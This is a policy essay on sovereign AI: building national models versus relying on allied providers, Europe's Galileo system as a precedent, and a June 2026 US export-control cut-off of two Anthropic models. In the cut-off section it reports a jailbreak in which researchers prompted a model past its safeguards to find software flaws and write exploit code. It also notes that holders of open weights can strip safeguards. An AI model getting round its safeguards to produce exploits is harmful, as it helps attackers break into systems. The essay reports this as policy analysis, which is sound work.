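# Should states build their own AI models or rely on allied providers?

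## The choice a state faces

Sovereign AI usually refers to a state's efforts to gain control over the artificial intelligence that its government and economy depend on. The most ambitious form is a national foundation model. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data. Developers can build many applications on the same one, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for sorting benefit claims. Only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of their time.

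A government can pay to train its own models, or it can rely on models that companies in an allied country build and control. Relying on an ally usually gets it a better model for far less money. It also gives another government legal power over a service that hospitals, ministries and armies may come to need. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the United States used this kind of power in June 2026, when an export-control order led the developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user.

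### Who has to choose

*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at around 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. Most of the remaining tenth is in Europe. Only 32 countries have AI-specific data centres.

The number of finished models is similarly skewed. South Korea's science ministry, using counts from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the United States produced 59 "notable" models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Eight is a lot for a country with South Korea's resources, though Brookings judges that the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

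Kratsios (2026), speaking as head of the White House's science and technology office, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that leading American AI platforms have a billion users and that more than three quarters of them log on from outside the United States. For those users, the United States is the supplier state, meaning the state with legal power over the company that provides the model, and the countries where they live are dependent states.

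Dependent states start from different positions. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea have AI companies and research institutes to build on. India wants models that work in its many languages. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have public money to spend, and the Saudi state already backs a company that develops Arabic models. American export controls delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts over 60 countries with a published AI strategy, but only a handful that have backed it with dedicated computing capacity. Most states therefore cannot train a frontier model and must decide whose model to use and how much of it to hold themselves.

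### How a model comes to exist

Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network, which are numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

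Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond the way users want. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images, and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks approve of. This takes less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. Finally, they add the other parts of the product, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests.

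Running a finished model, called inference, uses chips and electricity for every question, and models that reason at length before answering use more of both. A country that got an excellent model for free would still have to pay for inference every day.

A state can take a foreign base model and do the post-training itself. That gives it some control over language, tone and specialist knowledge at a fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. But post-training does not undo the effects of pre-training, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Another short cut is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it can help a state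 follow the frontier but cannot on its own move it forward.

### Using a model and holding it

A finished model is, physically, a file of weights. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run it.

Most users never have a copy of a model's weights. They use the model remotely, sending questions over the internet to a data centre that the developer runs or rents and getting answers back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access, and discontinue the model. Each of these powers leaves the customer exposed. A supplier state can order the company to use these powers to withdraw some or all access, which is a cut-off.

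An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer loses every power on that list over each downloaded copy, and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, released models "cannot be recalled". Such models therefore appeal to governments that fear a cut-off. But a downloaded copy stays as it was on the day of the download unless its holder updates it, and the holder also takes on the work of testing and securing it.

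The weights are also only one layer of a working service. The service needs chips, data centres and energy to run, and an application through which a doctor or a tax official can use it. Training takes data, and both training and upkeep take skilled staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a similar five-layer scheme (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and counts talent among the things that policy discussions tend to neglect.

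Foreign control enters at every layer of an AI system. American firms design most advanced AI chips, and Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. A foreign company can manage data stored on a domestic server, so *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localisation (the data stays in the country) from data sovereignty (the country has jurisdiction over the data and the technology that processes it). The paper adds that a fully domestic model can gradually pick up foreign dependencies as its operators update it and connect it to outside services. It criticises India for building computing capacity and models without a coordinated plan for this upkeep.

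No state owns every layer. Kratsios, whose job includes promoting American technology, called complete self-containment unrealistic "for any country". A government that announces it will build its own model is promising to own the weights and usually to gather some of the data and staff. The chips will almost certainly come from abroad.

### Six options between buying and building

Arranged by how much of the work a state takes into its own hands, the options are these:

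1. Remote access: the state uses a foreign model over the internet, and the developer keeps the weights.
2. Foreign model hosted at home: the developer's model runs in a data centre on national soil, under contract.
3. Foreign open-weight model: a ministry or local company downloads published weights, then runs and adapts them.
4. National sub-frontier model: a domestic developer trains a capable model that trails the frontier by months or years.
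5. National frontier model: a domestic developer trains a model at or near the highest existing capability.
6. Jointly built model: several states share the cost of a training run and the rights to what comes out of it.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what governments are buying. Its main example of a foreign model hosted at home is OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which the American developer OpenAI adapts its models to a partner country and, in about half of the 18 cases found, helps to build data centres there. The partner cannot inspect or retrain the model. The large American cloud companies also sell "air-gapped" systems, which are cut off from the supplier's global network and sometimes from the internet altogether, and should keep working if the supplier withdraws. Some of these systems may be less disconnected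 than the name suggests.

National programmes to build sub-frontier models are common. South Korea selected five teams to build foundation models and gave them funding and computing power. India's IT ministry chose the company Sarvam AI, and Nigeria worked with a local firm, Awarri, on a model for African languages. But training a national model from scratch is rarer than the marketing implies. Meinhardt and colleagues found that developers who localise AI mostly adapt American open-weight models. Such adaptations should be classed as foreign open-weight models, even when they are marketed as national. Strictly, a sovereign model is one that a state, or a developer under its jurisdiction, trained and can run without foreign permission.

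Jointly built models are mostly at the proposal stage. Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea share major training runs and that each build its own applications on the shared model.

Capability does not rise steadily along this list. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models lag the closed frontier by six months to a year. A national model that trails the frontier by two years is therefore worse than one the same government could download. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which some ministries will not accept, but a national sub-frontier model still has to offer something that a free foreign one does not.

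### What "sovereign" means

Governments, companies and scholars use "sovereign AI" for at least three conditions. The first is self-sufficiency, where a country makes every layer of the technology itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) calls this the "harder" notion and regards it as unfeasible for most countries. The second is operational control, where the state or company runs the system itself and decides how it works, wherever the parts came from. The third is assured access, a dependable promise that a foreign supplier will keep supplying.

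Officials tend to define AI sovereignty in ways that suit their national interests. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, India used the term at the New Delhi summit to mean indigenous capability built from the ground up, while France meant strategic autonomy from concentrated technological power. At the same event, Kratsios defined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", which suits a seller because a country can meet that standard by buying American. Four months later Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state in the same administration, called digital sovereignty a trap that leaves countries with undersized copies of last year's technology. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, compares the two positions and points out that neither official explained what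 assurance a partner has that Washington will not withdraw the technology.

Scholars tend to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. Singh and Sengupta give it a formula. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (*D*), computing infrastructure (*C*), models (*M*) and norms (*N*, the fit with local languages and values), then combine the scores:

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

Each *w* is the priority a government gives to one of the four pillars, and the weights add up to 1. Because spending on any pillar brings diminishing returns, a sensible government divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each pillar buys the same amount of sovereignty.

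That is a reasonable guide to budgeting but a poor one to security, because a sum lets strength in one pillar make up for a gap in another. A country that gives all four equal priority and has almost perfect scores for data, models and norms, but no computing capacity, would score about 0.75 despite having nowhere of its own to run its model. The weakest layer matters more than the average when the failure of any one layer stops the service.

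A practical definition of sovereign AI suits the choice between building and buying. A state has sovereign AI to the degree that it can keep the AI systems it depends on running and decide what they do, whatever a foreign government or company wants. Ownership matters only to the extent that it provides this control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) also distinguishes legal sovereignty (ownership and jurisdiction) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe, decide and act in practice), since an operator can own a data centre outright and still need an outside provider to monitor it.

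### Resilience and control

That practical sense contains two aims, resilience and control. Resilience means that the service keeps running when something goes wrong, including when a supplier cuts off access. Control means deciding how the model behaves, such as which requests it refuses and how it treats a disputed border, and who may use it, including whether the army can. A government that worries only about interruption might settle for a second foreign supplier, but one that wants to set the model's behaviour needs the weights and staff who can retrain them.

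Malaysia has gained some resilience but little control. It hosts data centres of both Amazon Web Services and the Chinese company Alibaba, which gives it an alternative if relations with either the United States or China worsen. But Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that the same policy may expose infrastructure in Malaysia to both American and Chinese law.

Japan is heading for the opposite combination. Its state-selected Noetra project, with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing Japanese foundation models for robots and industrial machines, so Japanese engineers will decide what the models learn and how they behave. The planned computing cluster will run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, and Brookings notes that this exposes the project to American jurisdiction.

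How much that exposure matters depends on how quickly it would cause harm. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, gives a parallel from defence. Britain owns its F-35 fighter jets, and the British government says they have no off switch, but Washington could withhold software updates and spare parts, and the fleet would decline over time. Chips are more like the jets than like a remote service. A processor already installed in Japan would keep working after an export ban, and the harm would come later, when it fails or when Japan cannot buy its successor. Access to a remotely hosted model can end the same day.

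## Why Europe built Galileo when GPS was free

European governments faced a similar choice in the 1990s. The United States provided the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, and most of Western Europe had been its ally for half a century. The Europeans still decided to spend billions of euros on their own system, Galileo, and they left an unusually full public record of their reasons, disagreements and costs.

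### How satellite navigation works

A navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time, along with data on its orbit. A receiver, such as the chip in a phone, compares the time stamped on the signal with the time it arrives. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite. Galileo's satellites orbit at an altitude of about 23,000 kilometres, so their signals take at least 77 thousandths of a second to reach the ground.

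With a perfect clock, a receiver would need only three distances. Each one places it somewhere on a sphere around a satellite, and three spheres meet at two points, of which normally only one is near the Earth. But phones have cheap clocks, and a clock error of one millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i*:

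$$\rho_i = \sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2+(z-z_i)^2} + c\,b$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured distance, $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$ is the satellite's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the receiver's clock error. The unknowns are *x*, *y*, *z* and *b*, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Extra satellites reduce the error and help most in streets where tall buildings block part of the sky.

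The equation for calculating a position does not depend on who owns the satellites. GPS, Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou are all global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Their operators publish the format of the civilian signals, which are on shared or neighbouring frequencies, so one chip can use them all. But each system keeps its own time, so a receiver that combines two systems must either read the difference between their clocks from the broadcast or use one more satellite to calculate it.

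### A free signal with an owner

GPS began as a military project in the 1970s, and the US Department of Defense declared it fully operational in 1995. By then pilots, farmers and surveyors around the world were using it, but the department still owned and controlled it. According to Hein's *Inside Galileo*, this worried European officials throughout the 1990s. Hein, a German engineer, took part in the talks with the Americans over Galileo and later worked on the system at the European Space Agency (ESA), so his account is that of a European insider.

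Because the United States owned GPS, it could degrade the civilian signal, and it did so deliberately until May 2000 to stop enemies from guiding weapons with GPS. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, the satellites broadcast the time with a small, varying error that could make civilian positions wrong by about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the error with a secret key. American forces turned the error off for most of the 1991 Gulf War because they had too few military receivers and many soldiers were carrying civilian ones, although Hein writes that the United States degraded the signal during that war.

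Users found ways around the policy. A ground station at a precisely surveyed spot can measure the error in each signal and broadcast a correction. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard ran such stations, which cancelled errors that the Pentagon was adding. Europe developed a version called EGNOS, which sends its corrections by satellite. According to a report of the French Assemblée nationale, it cuts the uncertainty of a position from 17 metres to 2. But EGNOS, which Hein calls "a patch, not a solution", mainly corrects GPS, so it is of little use if GPS goes away.

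In May 2000, President Bill Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. The Pentagon could still have turned it back on. The US government did not decide until 2007 to build the next generation of satellites without the feature, and by then Europe had already committed to Galileo.

### The argument in Europe, and the American reaction

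The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed a European role in satellite navigation in 1994. In 1999 it argued for a system under civilian control that would work alongside GPS without depending on it, and national ministers approved a first phase of studies that July.

The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) groups the motives of the Commission and its allies as political, economic and technological. They wanted Galileo to assert Europe's independence, pay for itself commercially, and be the most sophisticated navigation system available. In November 2000 the Commission predicted that the system would need no public subsidies from 2007.

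Hein is scathing about much of this. National delegations came to Brussels with wish lists of contracts for their own industries, and supporters used flawed statistics to promise jobs and industrial spin-offs. But he finds two of the reasons for Galileo sound. Europe wanted to end its reliance on a single system that a foreign military controlled, and it wanted to supply a technology that much of its economy would come to depend on. Those are also the two most common reasons for building a national AI model.

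Galileo baffled many Americans. Lieutenant Colonel Scott Beidleman of the US Air Force, who had worked on GPS, wrote that the project "approaches heresy from an American perspective". In *GPS versus Galileo* (2006), he attributed it to a mixture of independence, commerce and performance. He expected Galileo to serve civilians better than GPS until the Americans finished upgrading their satellites, which gave Europe limited time to win customers.

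The American government at first played down the need for Galileo and tried to prevent it. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's planned signals would interfere with American military signals. That month the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that if Europe fell behind in space its countries would become vassals of the United States.

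EU transport ministers approved the development of Galileo in March 2002, 15 months later than planned, after arguing about military use and how much private companies should pay. ESA's own member states did not approve it until May 2003 because they could not agree on whose industries would get the work.

### The 2004 agreement with the United States

American planners worried mainly about keeping the ability to jam civilian signals over a battlefield while their own troops used M-code, a new encrypted GPS signal. Jamming means broadcasting noise on a navigation system's frequencies, which blocks every signal there, friendly or hostile, so the plan works only if M-code has some frequencies to itself.

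Europe's early plans put Galileo's encrypted government signal on the same frequencies as M-code, the US military's GPS signal. The United States could not then have jammed the European signal without also jamming its own forces. If an enemy had obtained receivers for the European signal, American commanders would have had to either let the enemy navigate or lose M-code themselves. But moving the signal to other frequencies meant Europe had to accept that the United States could jam it in a war.

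European governments wanted a system that worked with GPS, since few people would buy a receiver that used Galileo alone. CORDIS's *Transport Council urges agreement with USA on interoperability of Galileo and GPS* records that ministers told the Commission to keep negotiating on this point. They also wanted European manufacturers to have fair access to the American market.

The two sides signed an agreement at Dromoland Castle in Ireland on 26 June 2004. Its main terms were these:

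- Europe moved its encrypted signal away from M-code.
- Both sides adopted a common design for their open civilian signals, and agreed to broadcast the gap between their system clocks, so that receivers could easily combine the two.
- Each side must consult the other before it makes any civil navigation system compulsory, and may not discriminate in trade, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*.
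- The preamble, which EUR-Lex reproduces, commits both sides to preventing misuse of satellite navigation without "unduly disrupting or degrading" the civilian signals.

Galileo protects Europe if the United States switches off or degrades GPS, but not if the United States jams Galileo in a war zone. Europe made such jamming easier when it moved Galileo's signal.

The European Commission (2004) proposed applying the agreement provisionally until every party had ratified it, and ratification took more than seven years. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/1089* (2022), the agreement entered into force on 12 December 2011 for ten years, and the parties then extended it unchanged for another five. That extension ends on 11 December 2026, and as of 5 December neither side appears to have announced a renewal or a replacement. A short lapse might matter little,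 since the Council adopted the last extension in June 2022, more than six months after the agreement had expired, and backdated it. The satellites already in orbit will keep broadcasting on the frequencies the parties chose.

### What it cost

In November 2000 the Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €3.33 billion. A private company was to pay at least two-thirds of deployment costs, operate the system, and recover its money from users. Commercial service was to begin in 2008.

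This public-private partnership never came about. Three groups of companies qualified to bid. One withdrew in summer 2004, and the other two merged into a single bidder in 2005, which ended the competition. National governments then blocked the talks for months while they disputed which companies should belong to the merged group and which countries should get the control centres and the headquarters. Negotiations began in January 2006 and stalled about a year later. In 2007 the EU decided to pay for everything itself.

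The auditors set the Commission's first estimate beside the one from 2007:

| Phase | Estimate in 2000 (€ million) | Estimate in 2007 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 80 | 80 |
| Development and validation | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Deployment | 2,150 | 3,400 |
| Total | 3,330 | 5,580 |
| Share borne by taxpayers | 1,800 | 5,580 |

The total cost had risen by two-thirds and the taxpayers' share had tripled. The programme was five years late and had launched no operational satellites by the end of 2008. It had launched an experimental satellite in December 2005, partly to secure the radio frequencies that an international body had allocated to Europe.

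The European Court of Auditors blamed Galileo's management. No organisation was clearly in charge of the programme, the Commission did not lead it, and member states intervened to benefit their own industries. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*, which summarises a draft of the audit, adds that the 2000 budget had no reserve for unforeseen costs and left out security requirements that later added €120 million. The Commission also never worked out what Galileo would cost if the EU bought it outright. The auditors concluded that the Commission had proposed the partnership to win political agreement.

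The partnership also had a commercial weakness that better management would not have fixed. A private operator would have had to earn much of its income by selling navigation to people who could already get it free from GPS.

France's national auditors later put the total much higher, at US$14.2 billion against an original budget of US$5 billion, according to Spatial Source, a trade publication that took the numbers from Sputnik News. SpaceWar's *European Satellite Project Over Budget 13 Years Late* reports that the system was due in 2008 and that the auditors did not expect it to run fully until 2021. Neither cost figure quite matches the Commission's accounts. The estimate made in 2000 left out running costs, which the Commission put at €220 million a year, so some of the apparent overrun may come from counting more kinds of cost.

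The EU publishes budgets for Galileo but no running total. The European Commission's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2011) gives €3.4 billion for Galileo and EGNOS together from 2007 to 2013. EU regulations then allotted the two systems about €7.1 billion for 2014 to 2020 and €9.0 billion for 2021 to 2027. Together these come to about €19.5 billion over 21 years, or roughly €2 a year for each person in the EU. That total covers building, operating and replacing the satellites, but not what the EU spent before 2007 or what ESA's members paid separately.

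### What Europe got

Galileo began its first services in December 2016. Its open signal is typically accurate to about a metre, and since 2023 a free correction service has brought that down to around 20 centimetres for receivers that can use it. Ordinary users mostly benefit without noticing, because their phones use Galileo and GPS together. A new version of EGNOS will correct both systems and, according to the Air and Space Academy's *European satellite navigation programs*, can run on Galileo alone if necessary. Galileo has had failures, including an outage of about a week in July 2019.

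Europe has also moved ahead in protecting civilians against spoofing, in which someone broadcasts fake satellite signals to lead a ship or aircraft off course. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) reports that a demonstration on 16 September 2026 produced the first civilian position for which a receiver could verify both the orbit and time data and the signal it was timing. Five satellites took part, broadcasting encrypted signals over Europe.

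Galileo's Public Regulated Service, the encrypted signal that Europe had to move in 2004, is meant for government users who need navigation to keep working in a crisis, such as emergency services, security forces and the military. Each member state controls who may use it.

Hein says many European military establishments regarded Galileo's encrypted signal as an expensive duplicate, because most of their countries already had access to the encrypted GPS signal through agreements with the United States, particularly within NATO. He adds that the encryption is imperfect, since specialists can track the signal without the key, and he questions whether the complex national systems for distributing keys are worth the money. Politicians complicated matters by presenting Galileo as a civilian system that the military "may use". Hein now thinks recent wars have made the case for a European military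 signal much stronger.

Competition from Galileo probably sped up some improvements to GPS. Hein quotes an American colleague who thanked Europe for "the best investment in GPS", because the American system had improved so much after a period of stagnation. Beidleman also wanted the United States to respond by making GPS more competitive. But the Americans had their own reasons to modernise, and the Clinton administration promised in 1996, before the Commission published its case for Galileo, to end Selective Availability within ten years. It is hard to tell from one remark and one recommendation how much difference Galileo made.

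Europe has still depended on foreign rockets to launch some Galileo satellites. It lost the use of Russian rockets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and its own new launcher, Ariane 6, was late. The EU therefore needed an American rocket, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2023) authorised the Commission to negotiate security procedures for launching Galileo satellites from US territory. SpaceX launched four satellites in 2024, and Ariane 6 launched its first two in December 2025.

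Europe must also keep spending on Galileo because satellites wear out. ESA ordered four more second-generation satellites in October 2026, which brought that fleet to 16 (ESA, 2026). Demand from abroad is also growing. RNTF's *Canada Opens Formal Talks on Galileo Access as Arctic GPS Accuracy Degrades* (2026) reports that Canada, which borders the United States, has opened formal talks on access to Galileo. The article is a repost by RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

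### China and Britain

The Commission wanted foreign partners from the start, partly to share the cost and partly because a system with many members would be harder for others to push aside. China signed a cooperation agreement in 2003, and in October 2004 a Chinese state agency joined the body managing Galileo's development. China put €5 million into that body's capital and promised more for Chinese companies working on the project, but it did not spend all of that money.

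The partnership faded as China's own system, BeiDou, matured. Chinese officials had little say in Galileo's management and no access to the encrypted service, and their role shrank further when the EU moved the work to one of its own agencies at the end of 2006. But China had launched its first two experimental satellites in 2000 and was keeping both options open, so Europe did not drive it to build BeiDou. In 2007 China launched a satellite that broadcast in bands planned for Galileo's encrypted signal, which started a long dispute over frequencies. BeiDou began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020.

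Britain helped to pay for Galileo as an EU member, and British companies built parts of it, but leaving the EU made Britain an outsider. EU rules, which Britain had approved, reserve the encrypted service for member states and for other countries that negotiate a special agreement. Even close allies need such an agreement. Agence Europe's *Council gives green light for Galileo negotiations with Norway and US* (2016) reports that ministers authorised access talks with Norway and the United States in June 2016, a few weeks before the British voted to leave the EU.

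The Commission then told London that, as a non-member, Britain could no longer work on the secure parts of the system. The government could have sought access to the encrypted signal as an outsider, but it would have had no part in designing or controlling it. Theresa May, then prime minister, announced in late 2018 that British forces would not rely on Galileo. Her government set aside £92 million to study a British system. Cost estimates ran to £5 billion, and the next government dropped the idea in September 2020. British phones still use Galileo's open signal. Britain had helped build Galileo to depend less on the United States, but its forces still rely on encrypted American GPS.

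### Where AI models differ from navigation satellites

- An extra user of GPS or Galileo costs the operator nothing, because receivers only listen, whereas an AI model costs more to run with every question.
- A navigation satellite works for ten years or more, and its signal does not become less useful because a rival launches a better one. An AI model can fall well behind the frontier within months.
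- Satellite navigation can help an enemy to aim a missile, but a user never holds the system itself. The holder of a model's weights does, and can strip out its safeguards and use it for purposes such as hacking.
- The operator of GPS cannot close one customer's account. It has to degrade the open signal for everyone or jam it across a whole area. An AI company can cut off a single ministry, or a single country, and go on serving the rest.

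## The June 2026 cut-off of two American models

Until June 2026 the United States had never used export controls to stop people from using an AI model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most users, American and foreign, could not use them for 19 days.

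### Nineteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists. That skill could help a criminal break into a bank's systems as well as help the bank repair them, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

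The main events were these:

- 9 June: Anthropic released both models.
- 12 June: The administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). At 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It now needed a licence before it could give either model to any "foreign person" in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Within hours it had disabled both models. Its older models stayed available.
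- 15 June: Anthropic met Commerce Department officials and the national cyber director to negotiate.
- 16 June: Bloomberg published the letter, which the government had kept secret.
- 26 June: Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off.
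- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returned worldwide. Mythos 5 was back only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

The cut-off probably did little direct harm to users of Fable 5. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools that used it. But the model had been out for only three days, so they could go back to what they had used the week before.

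The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious because security teams had fewer substitutes. Over 80 senior security specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, argued in an open letter that the order made it harder to find and fix software flaws, according to The Next Web. A future cut-off would do far more damage if it also covered older models, or if it came after ministries had spent a year building services on the model.

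### How serious was the bypass?

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration imposed the export control as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

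Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its statement of 12 June, it said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

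Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company chose the tests and had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement also left out the exploit code. Lutnick's letter gave no technical reasons, and the government does not appear to have published any since. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body, as the place where such assessments are done (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the case for an emergency order looks weak.

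Some people suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

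Whether the order came from alarm about hacking or from a grudge, allied users lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its own government in which dependent states had no part.

### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, technology can be exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, that counts as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". This is how the order could apply to foreigners inside the United States.

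BIS can control an item by publishing a rule that applies to every company, or by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, privately informing it that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this letter had not gone through any interagency review. BIS had sent such letters before, for example to the chip company Nvidia over sales to China.

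Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

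Formally this was a licence requirement rather than a ban, so Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve particular foreigners. That was no use for a public product, because Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users by its own count and would have had to work out which of them were foreign before it could apply for anyone.

Lawyers doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. When someone in Lyon sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent back. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and companies had relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if BIS already had that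 power.

The deemed-export rule has a similar problem. It applies only when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's user never receives any technology. The user sees neither the weights nor the source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers. But with effort, engineers can also reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program, and the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the rule.

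Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

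The order's scope is also hard to match to its legal grounds. The second ground concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, yet Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent".

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on the question. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

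A ruling against the government would help Anthropic's foreign customers in a future cut-off, but perhaps not quickly. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and Legion took 11 days just to file its complaint. A ministry that depends on an American model should plan as if the US government has the power to cut off its access.

### What has become of the power

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

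No second letter of this kind to an AI developer appears to have become public, but is-informed letters are confidential, so others may exist. The government has not turned the June order into a general rule. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

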